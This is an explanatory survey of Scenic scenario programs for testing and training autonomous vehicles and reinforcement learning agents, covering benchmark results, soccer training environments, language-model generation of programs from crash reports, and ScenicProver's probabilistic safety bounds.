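The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident scenarios. A generator creates the common ones from a short list of attributes, such as "ego turns right, one car ahead goes straight, another in the faster lane turns left". With up to three other road users, the attributes can be combined in more than a million ways.

The researchers considered two types of scenario, one with two other cars and one with two cars and a pedestrian, and selected 100 of each. They measured the distance between two scenarios by counting the attributes that differ. Starting from a small selection, their algorithm repeatedly added the scenario furthest from those already chosen. Every scenario they left out differed from at least one selected scenario in at most two attributes.

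Scenarios that differ in only two attributes can still test different skills. For example, a car ahead that goes straight and an oncoming car that turns left differ only in position and manoeuvre. The selection does include every manoeuvre and every position at least once, as well as every combination of the two for the other vehicles.

The near-accident scenarios come from collision reports that self-driving companies filed with the state of California. A language model helped turn these reports into Scenic programs.

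### A rule-based and a learned driver

The researchers tested two drivers in the MetaDrive simulator. One is a rule-based planner that follows a given path. The other is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, a common algorithm. A bandit sampler chose 30 sets of parameters for each scenario, which makes 6,810 runs per driver, at about 20 seconds each:

| Scenarios | Driver | Runs with a broken rule (%) | Average error value | Highest error value |
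|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, cars only | rule-based | 76.6 | 0.127 | 0.979 |
| | learned | 96.9 | 0.134 | 0.995 |
| Common, with pedestrians | rule-based | 86.4 | 0.124 | 0.979 |
| | learned | 97.7 | 0.161 | 0.933 |
| Near-accident, cars only | rule-based | 99.3 | 0.470 | 0.999 |
| | learned | 96.5 | 0.252 | 0.979 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 98.0 | 0.265 | 0.658 |
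| | learned | 92.7 | 0.105 | 0.657 |

A run counts as a counterexample if it breaks any rule, so harsh braking can add as much to the rate as hitting a pedestrian. The rates of 77% to 99% therefore give little information by themselves about how serious the violations were. In a strict ranking of 19 rules, breaking only the lowest rule gives an error value of 1/524,287 of the maximum, and breaking only the highest gives about half the maximum, but each run counts as one counterexample.

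In common scenarios with cars only, the learned driver broke a rule in far more runs than the rule-based driver, but their average error values were almost the same. In near-accident scenarios with cars only, both broke rules at similar rates, but the rule-based driver's average error value was nearly twice as high. This may be because it follows a given path and has few ways to respond when another vehicle does something unexpected.

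Even the average does not show how often a driver broke the most important rules. Under a strict ranking, a driver that breaks only the top rule in half of its runs, and nothing in the others, averages about 0.25, as does a driver that breaks only the second-highest rule in every run. Separate rates for each group of rules would distinguish a driver that often hits people from one that often leaves the road. The averages also come from a search that favours failures, so they do not estimate how either driver would perform on random samples from the same programs.

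The driving in a counterexample may be the best that any driver could have done. In one *ScenicRules* scenario, an oncoming car turns left across the ego's path. In one run the ego hit the car, and in another the ego swerved, avoiding the collision but leaving the drivable area. The error value is correctly less severe for the swerve, but it doesn't show whether the ego could have stayed on the road by braking earlier. To find out, one would have to search the ego's possible actions in the same situation for a path that the rulebook ranks higher.

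## Training and testing reinforcement learning agents on scenario programs

The learned driver in the *ScenicRules* tests was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. In each practice run, or episode, the agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The agent practices only the situations that come up in its episodes. If every soccer episode starts with the players and the ball in the same places, an agent can score by learning one fixed sequence of moves, such as running diagonally for two seconds and then shooting. That sequence may fail when the ball starts somewhere else.

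A scenario program can vary the starting situations during training. It can also test a finished agent in situations it has not practised.

### Cart-pole and mountain car

In the 2019 VerifAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues tested an agent on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They trained a neural network with the PPO algorithm for 100,000 episodes, then varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The training reward was negative if the cart moved more than 2.4 m or the pole leaned more than 12 degrees, and the test used slightly different limits. The network failed in 38 of 1,000 configurations.

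The paper is unclear about how VerifAI chose the configurations. The text describes a search guided by the reward, but the plot's caption describes the samples as random. If they were random and independent, the failure rate over the tested ranges is probably between 3% and 5%. If the search was guided towards failures, the rate is probably below 3.8%. Some of the 38 configurations may have been impossible for any controller, for example because the pole started out leaning too far. To find out, one could test them with a controller designed for each pole's exact mass and length.

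In the second experiment, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. To find out which training settings produce a working controller, the researchers varied the training algorithm and the size of the training set, and measured how far from the goal the trained car ended up.

VerifAI's falsifier searches for low scores, so the sign of the score was reversed to make it find settings where the car succeeds. The original score, ρ, is positive if the car reaches the goal and negative if it falls short. The falsifier minimises −ρ and records any setting with a negative result in the error table as a "counterexample". A setting with ρ = 0.1 gets −0.1 and is recorded, while one with ρ = −0.3 gets 0.3 and is not. The error table therefore lists the settings in which the car reaches the goal.

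This trick works for any design question with a numerical measure of success, but in reinforcement learning each test includes a full training run. Repeating a run with the same settings can also give very different results, so a setting that worked once may not work again.

### A soccer situation as a program

In *Scenic4RL*, Azad, Kim and colleagues (2021) used Scenic for training as well as testing. They connected it to Google Research Football, a soccer simulator for reinforcement learning, and later published the work as *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning*.

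One of the simulator's standard exercises has two attackers facing a defender and a goalkeeper. Its original file puts every player at fixed coordinates, with the ball at (0.7, −0.28). The Scenic version makes the positions random. Shortened, and with some names changed, it looks like this:

```
striker = LeftAM on left_penalty_arc_region,
    facing north, with behavior StrikerBehavior()
ego = LeftLM ahead of striker by Range(5, 10),
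    facing toward striker, with behavior PassOrShoot(striker)
Ball ahead of ego by 0.1
RightRB left of ego by Range(3, 5)
LeftGK
RightGK
```

`Left` is the agent's team, `Right` is the opposing team, and the last two letters give a player's role. The goalkeepers have no stated positions, so they take the defaults for their role. The ego either passes to the striker or dribbles towards the goal and shoots, with equal probability. The striker waits, shoots at a corner of the goal once it has the ball, and switches to a zigzag dribble when an opponent comes too close. The program uses Scenic 2 syntax.

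Azad and colleagues describe a scenario as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning:

(S, A, p, r, ρ₀).

S is the set of possible states and A is the set of possible actions. p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a) is the reward, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. (ρ₀ is unrelated to robustness.) The simulator determines S and A. The Scenic program determines ρ₀, influences p through the behaviours of the other players, and can define r with a monitor that checks for rewarded events at every step.

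Training runs through OpenAI Gym, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. At the start of an episode, Scenic samples the starting positions. At each step, the learning algorithm sends the agent's action, Scenic determines the actions of the players the agent does not control, and the simulator carries out all the actions. The algorithm then receives the new observation and the reward. Any algorithm that works with Gym can therefore train on a Scenic program without changes.

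In a test with random actions, 20,000 steps took 74 seconds in the original simulator and 222 seconds through Scenic, about three times as long. Part of the delay came from the software rewriting a file at the start of every episode, which the researchers planned to change.

*EmbodiedStudio* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) describes a newer platform for robots that divides environments in a similar way. A coding agent writes separate programs for the scene, the task, the robot's behaviour and the scoring. The platform also freezes each version of an environment so that later evaluations can reuse it unchanged.

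### Thirteen mini-games

The simulator came with 11 scenarios, all about attacking. Azad and colleagues added nine about defending and four more about attacking. The simulator's built-in opponents didn't always play as a scenario required. For example, in a one-on-one, the opponent didn't attack the goal aggressively enough, so they wrote its behaviour in Scenic.

The agents were trained with PPO for 5 million steps per scenario, using three random seeds for each. An agent received +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. An episode ended after a goal, when the ball left the field, or when possession changed. A perfect attacker therefore averages +1, while a good defender averages close to 0.

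The agents averaged about 0.7 in an easy crossing scenario but learned almost nothing in a hard one. In a scenario with eleven attackers against a goalkeeper, one training run reached 0.93 and the other two learned nothing. A search that trains only once per setting, like the mountain-car one, can miss this variation between runs.

Azad and colleagues also wrote 18 programs to test whether trained agents could handle different starting positions, one for each new scenario and one for each of five original scenarios. The test programs changed where players started but kept the formation and the players' behaviours. Performance dropped noticeably in most of the attacking scenarios and much less in the defending ones. During training, most of the attacking scenarios had used one fixed starting position, while all the defending ones had used a distribution. The researchers suspect that the varied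 starting positions helped the agents generalise.

That is plausible, but the comparison also mixes attack with defence, and defending may depend less on the exact starting positions. The tests may also have differed in difficulty. In the pass-and-shoot test, the players started on the opposite side of the field, a much larger change than moving everyone by a few metres. The network's input is a set of grids marking where the players and the ball are, so the mirrored positions may have put marks in cells that were nearly always empty in training. A cleaner experiment would train two agents on the same scenario, one from a fixed start and one from a distribution of starts, and test both on the same new positions.

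Because the training and test conditions are both programs, readers can at least see how they differ. In many other benchmarks, the generation process is opaque, so readers can't easily tell how similar the training and test environments are.

### Demonstrations from scripted players

In the hard crossing scenario, an agent that starts with random actions may hardly ever score, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from, though demonstrations can help.

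Azad and colleagues wrote scripted policies in Scenic for five attacking scenarios in which PPO had performed relatively poorly. The scripts did not score consistently, but the researchers kept only episodes that ended in a goal. From these episodes they collected 10,000 pairs per scenario, each containing an observation and the action the script took. They first used 8,000 of the pairs to train a network to predict the action from the observation, a method called behaviour cloning. They then trained the network with PPO for 5 million steps.

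The demonstrations significantly improved results in three of the five scenarios, including some that PPO alone had not solved, and results in the other two were comparable. The 8,000 examples equal only 0.16% of the 5 million PPO steps, so they add little work if someone can write a script that scores occasionally. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because there were few training runs and their outcomes varied widely.

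The comparison shows the value of an engineer's soccer knowledge more than the value of random starting positions. Scenic helped by making that knowledge easy to write down, with ready-made skills such as passing to a teammate or dribbling to a point.

### Hand-written programs, randomisation and curricula

A fixed program uses the same distribution throughout training, even after the agent has mastered most of the situations. Two common alternatives choose training situations differently:

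| Method | How it chooses situations | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | samples from the distribution its author wrote | the author knows which situations matter and how often the agent should practise them |
| Domain randomisation | samples evenly from parameter ranges or a set of scenarios | the ranges include what the agent will face, and all situations are about equally useful |
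| Automatic curriculum | changes the sampling as the agent improves | its measure of progress identifies situations the agent can learn from next |

The first two overlap, because a Scenic program with only uniform ranges is a form of domain randomisation, though its constraints still rule out impossible scenes, such as cars occupying the same space. Robot training often randomises appearance and shape as well as position. In *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robots, a robot may have to pick up a cup, a glass or cutlery, so that it learns to handle different shapes.

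Curriculum learning orders the settings in which an agent trains, usually from simpler to more complex (*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, 2026). An engineer can set the order by hand, for example by adding more dangerous traffic in each phase. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) also describes automatic methods. One treats choosing what to practise as a multi-armed bandit problem and bases the choice on past rewards. Another uses temporal-difference errors, which measure how far the agent's predictions of future reward were from what it then experienced.

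One simple way to choose training situations is to score each by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate there. A success rate of 50% gives 0.25, while 1% and 99% both give about 0.01, so the sampler favours situations in which the agent sometimes succeeds. Choosing the hardest situations would not work well, since an agent learns little from ones it always fails. Success rates change during training, however, so a score based on old episodes can be out of date.

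In the largest direct comparison, *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many traffic scenarios at once. With an automatic curriculum, agents reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than with domain randomisation, and training took 77% less time. The automatic curriculum also outperformed hand-designed ones that ranked scenarios by their attributes, with one exception at the largest scale.

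This is strong evidence that uniform sampling wastes training time. The main result concerns learning speed, though, and does not show that a curriculum ultimately produces a safer driver. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) tracked which scenarios such a curriculum selects in the CARLA simulator. As training progressed, the scenarios contained more vehicles and obstacles than under domain randomisation, but their number sometimes fell as the curriculum adjusted to the agent's abilities.

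Neither comparison included a Scenic program. The hand-designed curricula are the closest substitute, but they ordered existing scenarios, whereas a Scenic author defines which scenarios can occur. To combine the two, a Scenic program could define the valid situations and leave some parameters to an outside sampler, as it does for VerifAI. The sampler would then search for situations the agent can learn from instead of situations in which it fails.

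Speed is an obstacle to doing this at the scale of GPUDrive. At the rate of about 90 steps per second that Azad and colleagues measured, a single process would take 128 days to run a billion steps. According to Scenic's version history, Scenic 3 can save sampled scenes and restore them later, so a training run need not wait for sampling. But behaviours written in Scenic still have to run at every step.

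### Drivers trained on dangerous scenes

In *ChatScene*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) also used Scenic programs to improve learned drivers. A language model helped assemble the programs, which describe dangerous situations in CARLA. In one, a car ahead of the ego drives at up to 10 m/s and brakes once the ego comes within a random distance, between 0 and 20 m. The program defines no behaviour for the ego because a network trained by reinforcement learning drives it.

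Sampling alone would waste some of these runs. Scenic measures the distance between the cars' centres, so two 5 m long cars touch when their centres are 5 m apart. In a quarter of the draws, the braking threshold is less than 5 m, so the car ahead never brakes before a collision. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the parameters to make the scenes riskier.

Several driving agents were then trained further on some of the scenarios and tested on the rest, as well as on scenarios from earlier methods. Their average collision rates fell by at least 9%, a better result than existing methods achieved.

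A 2025 study extended this approach. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a Scenic program for one dangerous road user, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. They then alter the paths of surrounding cars to block the ego's view and leave it less room to escape. They tested drivers trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) on 800 scenarios per method:

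| Scenario generator | Average collision rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Four older methods | 40.1 to 49.3 |
| *ChatScene* | 75.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 82.0 |

Their headline increase of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points from the average of the five earlier methods. The gain over *ChatScene*, the strongest of the five, is 6.9 points, and *ChatScene* caused slightly more collisions in two of the eight types of situation.

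Liu and colleagues also trained driving agents on their scenarios. The agents became substantially more robust and made safer decisions on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. This is the strongest recent result for training on Scenic programs, because the improvement carried over to data from outside the simulator. However, the traffic in nuScenes is recorded, so it could not react to the agents' decisions.

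The surrounding cars in the simulated tests don't react to the driver either. They replay paths that the researchers optimised in advance, so a driver that brakes half a second earlier may reach the danger point after the cars have moved on. Some of the improvement in simulation could come from this change in timing rather than from learning to handle the danger. Cars with Scenic behaviours that respond to the driver would make a harder test.

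As in the *ScenicRules* tests, some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, and such scenarios are of little use for training. The researchers concluded from human judgments and tests with real vehicles that the scenarios were plausible and critical, but this doesn't establish that a good driver could have avoided the collisions.

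## Writing scenario programs from crash reports and plain language

Someone has to write each scenario program, and a search can only find failures in situations that its program includes. Few people know Scenic well enough to write many programs. In *ScenicNL*, Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024) reported fewer than 30 public examples and set out to have language models write programs from descriptions of real crashes.

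Crash reports are useful because they describe situations an engineer might not think of. California requires companies to report every collision involving an autonomous vehicle, and Elmaaroufi and colleagues collected more than 500 of these reports from a five-year period.

### One crash or a range of crashes

One of the reports describes a cyclist colliding with a paused autonomous car at an intersection in San Francisco. It leaves out the weather, the time of day, the layout of the intersection, and how the car and the cyclist behaved before the collision.

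To reconstruct such a crash as a single simulation, an engineer has to pick one value for each missing detail. Suppose the car's software fails only if the cyclist rides faster than 7 m/s. A reconstruction at 5 m/s doesn't trigger the failure, but a Scenic program that draws the speed from `Range(3, 8)` triggers it in about a fifth of its runs. The engineer can also change the weather or the cyclist's direction by editing a line or two of the program. *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023) had already used GPT-4 to write Scenic programs from short English descriptions, with random sampling for details the descriptions left open.

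A single reconstruction is easier to check, though, because a Scenic program has no single outcome to compare with the report, and many of its runs may not end in a crash. In *TRACE* (2026), a language model infers where the vehicles started, and the software then compares the simulated crash with the report. The simulated crash must happen within 5 m of the reported location, and each vehicle must turn or go straight as reported. The reports give the point of impact as a position on a clock face, and the simulated position may differ by up to two hours, so five of the 12 positions count as a match.

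### ScenicNL's chain of prompts

ScenicNL separates reasoning about the crash, which the language model does in English, from writing code:

1. Software extracts the text from the scanned report.
2. A prompt tells the model to play three crash experts, who each list the relevant objects and then agree on a final list. For the San Francisco crash, one expert included the car's rear fender and another included the intersection, but the final list contained only the car and the cyclist.
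3. The model writes questions about missing details, such as speeds, positions and the type of road.
4. The three experts debate the answers. Where the report doesn't settle a question, they give a probability distribution.
5. The model writes the program in parts: constants, behaviours and spatial relations. It receives similar programs as examples, and a method called constrained decoding restricts which symbols it can produce next.
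6. The Scenic compiler checks each part. If it finds an error, the model receives the error message and tries again. In one case, the model had left out the quotation marks around the name of a truck.
7. ScenicNL joins the parts and runs the whole program, again returning any errors to the model.

About 90% of the resulting programs compiled. With a single prompt that described Scenic, only 1% did, and adding example programs raised this to 11%. Constrained decoding alone reached 26%. None of these simpler methods used compiler feedback, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chain of prompts from that of the repeated corrections.

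Experts also rated how accurately the programs matched the reports, and ScenicNL scored 4.1 out of 5, where 4 means that only minor details are missing. But they rated only the easy reports, those with one moving road user, such as a car that hits a stationary autonomous vehicle from behind. Most reports of medium difficulty needed places that CARLA's standard maps lack, such as parking lots. The hard reports had three or more moving road users or complicated manoeuvres, which required further prompting.

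ScenicNL took about 110 seconds per program and relied partly on GPT-3.5, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Newer models do about as well with much simpler prompts. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour et al., 2025) summarises a study by Xu that compared several methods on 100 crash cases. About 80% of the programs generated by ScenicNL compiled, as did a similar share of those generated from a prompt containing example programs. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, 90% compiled.

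*ScenicRules* used a similarly simple method to produce its 27 near-accident programs. The researchers summarised each California report in a paragraph and gave the summary to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their prompt explained the usual structure and essential syntax of a Scenic program and included a few descriptions paired with finished programs. The model took about 30 seconds per program, and a person typically had to make only minor corrections. This is practical for 27 programs, but if reading and correcting each one takes ten minutes, 500 would take more than 80 hours.

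### Compiling, running and matching the description

A generated program has to pass three separate tests:

- It compiles, which means that Scenic accepts the code. A file that contains only comments also compiles.
- It runs, which means that Scenic can sample a scene and the simulator can play it out. A program that needs a four-way intersection compiles but cannot run on a map without one.
- It matches the description. If the cyclist comes from the left instead of the right, the program may still compile and run perfectly.

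Elmaaroufi and colleagues measured the first and the third. They ran the programs to find errors but did not separately report how many ran successfully. Far more programs may compile than run successfully. In Xu's study, 99.9% of the programs from a small model trained for the task compiled, but only 58.7% produced a valid simulation.

Bauerfeind and colleagues measured all three. They collected 146 Scenic programs with English descriptions, set aside 30 of them as test cases, and compared 13 models with 14 ways of prompting. Eleven researchers with experience in automotive research then judged the simulations from five of the models:

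| Model | Compiled (%) | Could produce a simulation (%) | Simulations obtained for review | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 70 | 20 | minor flaws |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 83 | 77 | 23 | high overall |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 90 | 83 | 21 | key elements often missing or added |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73 | 53 | 15 | close to the descriptions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 40 | 11 | high, but mostly easy, static scenes |

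The smallest model in the table had the highest compilation rate but produced some of the least accurate simulations. The experts preferred GPT-4o. It scored 52.8 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for the original human-checked programs. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score, and it can run on a company's own computer, which keeps costs down and data private. The five models together earned 67% of the possible points on easy cases, 47% on medium ones and 24% on hard ones.

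With only 30 test cases, 87% and 83% differ by a single program. The prompts mattered more than the choice between the leading models. None of GPT-4o's programs compiled when it received only the task, but 87% did when it was also given three similar example programs and a series of reasoning steps. Those examples came from the same collection as the test cases, and 29 of its 146 programs were filled in from one template, so some of the examples may have been close to the right answer.

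Since expert reviews take time, Bauerfeind and colleagues also looked for an automatic measure that agrees with them. One candidate was edit similarity:

1 − (number of single-character changes needed) / (length of the longer program).

Changing `Range(5, 15)` to `Range(5, 95)` alters one of 12 characters, so the similarity is still 0.92, although the new range allows a gap of 95 m. Renaming every variable lowers the score without affecting the scenario. The measure worked fairly well for comparing models, whose average scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' ratings. For individual programs the correlation was only 0.26, so an engineer cannot use the measure to decide which programs to trust.

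All the models in this comparison are now old, and current ones write better code. Compilation rates also depend heavily on what the descriptions contain. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used 123 scenarios, including many from United Nations vehicle regulations and NHTSA's lists of crash types. Bauerfeind and colleagues had good results with the general approach of retrieving examples and then writing the whole program at once, but on these scenarios it produced code that compiled in only 16% of cases. Assembling programs from stored pieces of code produced code that compiled in 30%.

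Gao and colleagues' own method reached 76%. It splits the description into the road layout, the ego's behaviour, the other road users and any restrictions. The language model writes the code for each part in turn, with the code written so far as input, which makes the parts more likely to fit together. Gao and colleagues also scored what the programs meant separately from whether they compiled.

### Leaving the code to templates

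Another way to avoid syntax errors is to have ordinary software write the Scenic code. In *TrafficAlign* (2026), a language model only describes the traffic situation in English, and a rule-based converter turns the description into a program.

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, convert a crash report into a structured form before generating the program. They call the form Extended Scenic, but it is a layer on top of Scenic and leaves the language unchanged. The form's four parts describe the environment, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rules involved. Most entries come from short lists, such as "straight", "curve" or "intersection" for the road. GPT-4o mini fills in the form from a crash's written summary and sketch, then checks its entries against both. A template for the relevant road type then turns the form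 into Scenic code.

The template also adds the variation, for instance by changing a speed of 10 m/s to `VerifaiRange(8, 12)`. One report can then produce thousands of tests, and the language model doesn't have to write any Scenic.

Safa and colleagues tested the method on reports from CIREN, an NHTSA database of 2,538 crash investigations. For 50 cases, they compared the forms the model filled in with forms filled in by people. The model's entries for the environment and the road were all correct, and those for the vehicles and the traffic rules were 97% to 98% correct. Two people also compared 20 simulated scenes with the original reports. For the two best scenarios, more than 80% of their ratings were "match", the highest of four grades. Both tests measure whether the meaning is right. The researchers also ran the programs but report no rate for compiling or running.

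They then generated 2,000 variations of each scenario in CARLA, with Autoware driving the ego vehicle, while a monitor checked for violations of 11 California traffic rules. They list results for six scenarios, each of which produced one to three kinds of violation. These included driving on the wrong side of the road, unsafe overtaking and running a red light.

Many of these violations were part of the original crash. In one report, a driver fell asleep and drifted across the centreline. In another, a vehicle's brakes failed and it entered a T-junction. Recreating such a violation shows that the reconstruction works, but it doesn't reveal a fault in Autoware. Safa and colleagues write that the variations also exposed failures their reviewers had not anticipated, including some in Autoware's control of the vehicle. Those failures are more useful to Autoware's developers, but the paper doesn't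 count them.

### Probabilities missing from the report

A program can pass all three tests and still contain numbers that no one observed. For the San Francisco crash, ScenicNL wrote

`BIKE_SPEED = Normal(10, 1)`

Speeds in Scenic are in metres per second, so the average is 36 km/h, and 95% of the sampled cyclists ride at about 29 to 43 km/h. A cyclist at an ordinary city speed of 18 km/h would come up less than once in a million runs. The problem isn't visible in the syntax, and someone who watches a few simulations might not notice it either.

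The meaning of the distribution is also unclear. Elmaaroufi and colleagues use its width to express how confident the simulated experts are about this one crash. To estimate how often the car would fail in traffic, a tester would need to know how much speed varies among cyclists. Suppose the car fails whenever the cyclist is faster than 11 m/s. `Normal(10, 1)` gives a failure rate of 16%, `Range(3, 12)` gives 11%, and `Normal(5, 1)` gives practically zero. A report that doesn't include the cyclist's speed is compatible with all three distributions.

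Fixed defaults cause the opposite problem, because they remove variation that should be there. When a description doesn't mention the conditions, Chat2Scenic uses one town, clear weather at noon and a Lincoln MKZ. Safa and colleagues' software defaults to a speed of 10 m/s for vehicles and to the other vehicle coming from the opposite direction, which they consider the most dangerous arrangement.

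The summary of the crash with the sleeping driver gives no speeds. With the default range, both cars would drive at 8 to 12 m/s (29 to 43 km/h) in all 2,000 variations. If both cars were driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the actual crash, they would have approached each other at 50 m/s instead of about 20 m/s. From 100 m apart, the ego would have had 2 seconds to react instead of 5. Autoware could avoid a collision in every variation and still fail in the crash the program is supposed to represent.

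As with hand-written programs, invented probabilities matter much more for estimating failure rates than for finding failures. A crash report cannot supply the right probabilities because it omits the many similar encounters that ended safely. I think generated programs should therefore mark which values came from the report and which the model guessed, so that testers can replace the guesses with measurements or at least check whether changing them affects the results.

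Data from other crashes could narrow some of the guesses. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which uses a small library of real crashes to guide a generative traffic model, without writing a scenario program. Differences in safety among five driving planners were clearer in its scenarios than in ordinary recorded traffic.

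## ScenicProver and probability bounds for whole systems

A Scenic program gives every situation it describes a definite probability, so a system also has a definite failure rate under that program, even if nobody knows what it is. Independent random runs can put a limit on the rate. Suppose a car completes 3,000 runs without failing. If it fails with probability p in each run, the chance of 3,000 safe runs is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this chance to 5% gives

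p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If the car's failure rate were above about 0.1%, it would get through all 3,000 runs less than 5% of the time. Testers therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The 95% refers to the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in 20. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%, while lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

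The calculation requires independent runs drawn from the program's own distribution, and the number of runs must be fixed in advance. A tester who keeps going until the result looks good will tend to get too low a limit. Runs from an active sampler don't qualify, because after a few near misses in daylight the sampler might produce 3,000 safe runs in daytime scenes even though the car fails on every rainy night. Runs from a Halton sequence don't qualify either, because its points are not independent. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) note in *ScenicProver* that falsification finds counterexamples but gives no probabilistic guarantee.

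### Components, contracts and evidence

When testers run a complete system this way, any change to the system invalidates the earlier runs, and they cannot use what they already know about its parts. ScenicProver, a tool built on Scenic, lets them divide the system into components and combine evidence about each. A component has inputs and outputs that connect it to other components, and may also receive sensor readings from the environment and take actions that affect it. A component can be readable code or a black box such as a neural network.

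An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, both written in temporal logic. It requires G to hold in every run where A holds. For example, a radar's contract may assume that the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide and guarantee a distance reading within 0.1 m of the true value. If the car ahead is narrower, the radar satisfies the contract whatever it reports.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

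- Tests: Scenic samples and simulates runs, and the tool computes a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the calculation above to any number of failures.
- Proofs: the user writes a proof, and the proof checker Lean 4 verifies it. The contract then holds with probability 1. This works only for components written in a small part of Scenic, mainly arithmetic and functions such as minimum and maximum.
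- Outside assumptions: the user states that a contract holds with a certain probability and confidence, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it.

The tool then combines the contracts. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the results are:

| Operation | Use | Probability of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | replace a contract with a weaker one that follows from it | at least p₁ |
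| Composition | join the contracts of connected components | at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Conjunction or strong merge | require two contracts of the same component | at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Weak merge | use one contract in some conditions and another in the rest | at least the average of p₁ and p₂, weighted by how often each applies |

The formula p₁ + p₂ − 1 covers the worst case, in which the two contracts never fail in the same run and their failure probabilities add up. If the contracts hold with 99% and 98% probability, both hold together with at least 97% probability. The confidence levels multiply, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption matters little at high confidence. For example, two levels of 99.9% multiply to 99.8%, and the worst case without independence is also 99.8%, to one decimal place.

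ScenicProver can also print the whole argument as an assurance case, the kind of structured document developers use in certifying aircraft. It lists every test, proof and assumption behind the final figure.

### An emergency brake with three distance sensors

The main case study is a car that has an automatic emergency brake and must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. Radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the perception system takes the median of the three. A controller sets the throttle, and a safety filter overrides it with full braking when the estimated distance is too short. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that the filter always does this. The controller needed no contract of its own, because the proof holds whatever throttle it sets.

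They assumed that full braking slows the car by a fixed amount per time step with at least 99% probability, at 99.9% confidence. Another proof shows that if the distance estimate is accurate to 0.1 m and the filter and brakes work, the car keeps its distance. It assumes that the car starts from rest with enough space in front and that neither car exceeds 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h).

The perception system still needed evidence. The researchers assumed that the radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. For example, if the true distance is 20 m and the sensors read 20.05, 19.95 and 23 m, the median is 20.05 m. Both conditions hold in about 35% of cases. ScenicProver can check the weather and the car's width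 before a simulation starts, count these cases as correct, and simulate only the other 65%.

Vin and colleagues compared this analysis with one that tested perception in all conditions. Each had 8 hours for simulation:

| | All conditions tested | Sensor guarantees used |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs, without those Scenic rejected | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Further cases covered by the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
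| Runs with a distance error above 0.1 m | 220 | 197 |
| Perception accurate, at 99.9% confidence | at least 92.55% | at least 95.59% |
| Car keeps its distance, at 99.8% confidence | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |

The last row follows from the row above it and the assumed 99% for the brakes: 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59. With the sensor guarantees, the analysis reached 93.27% after 15 minutes, more than the analysis without them reached in 8 hours.

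Both analyses tested only perception and relied on the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes, although Vin and colleagues describe the weaker result as what testing the system as a single block can provide. A true single-block test would count how often the car came within 5 m of the one ahead. A brief distance error of 0.2 m breaks the perception contract but may have no effect on the gap, so this test could give a better result than either analysis. If the car had kept its distance in all 3,594 runs, the lower limit would be about 99.8%.

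The error counts are another reason to doubt the higher figure. If the sensor guarantees held in the simulation, both analyses would estimate the same overall error rate. The first gives 220/3,594, or 6.1%, and the second gives 197/5,519, or 3.6%, a difference of more than five standard errors. Either the simulated sensors sometimes violated the guarantees that the proof relies on, or the two analyses sampled different situations. If the guarantees failed, the 95.59% for perception is too high, because the first analysis alone puts the true figure below about 95.1%.

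### A drone near a wall

A second case study does include a true single-block test. A drone must stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and, separately, from camera images. Vin and colleagues assumed that both estimates are accurate to 0.3 m when satellite reception is good and wind is limited, and that the drone follows its commands closely enough in such wind. They proved from these assumptions that the drone keeps its distance, and they tested the remaining conditions in simulation.

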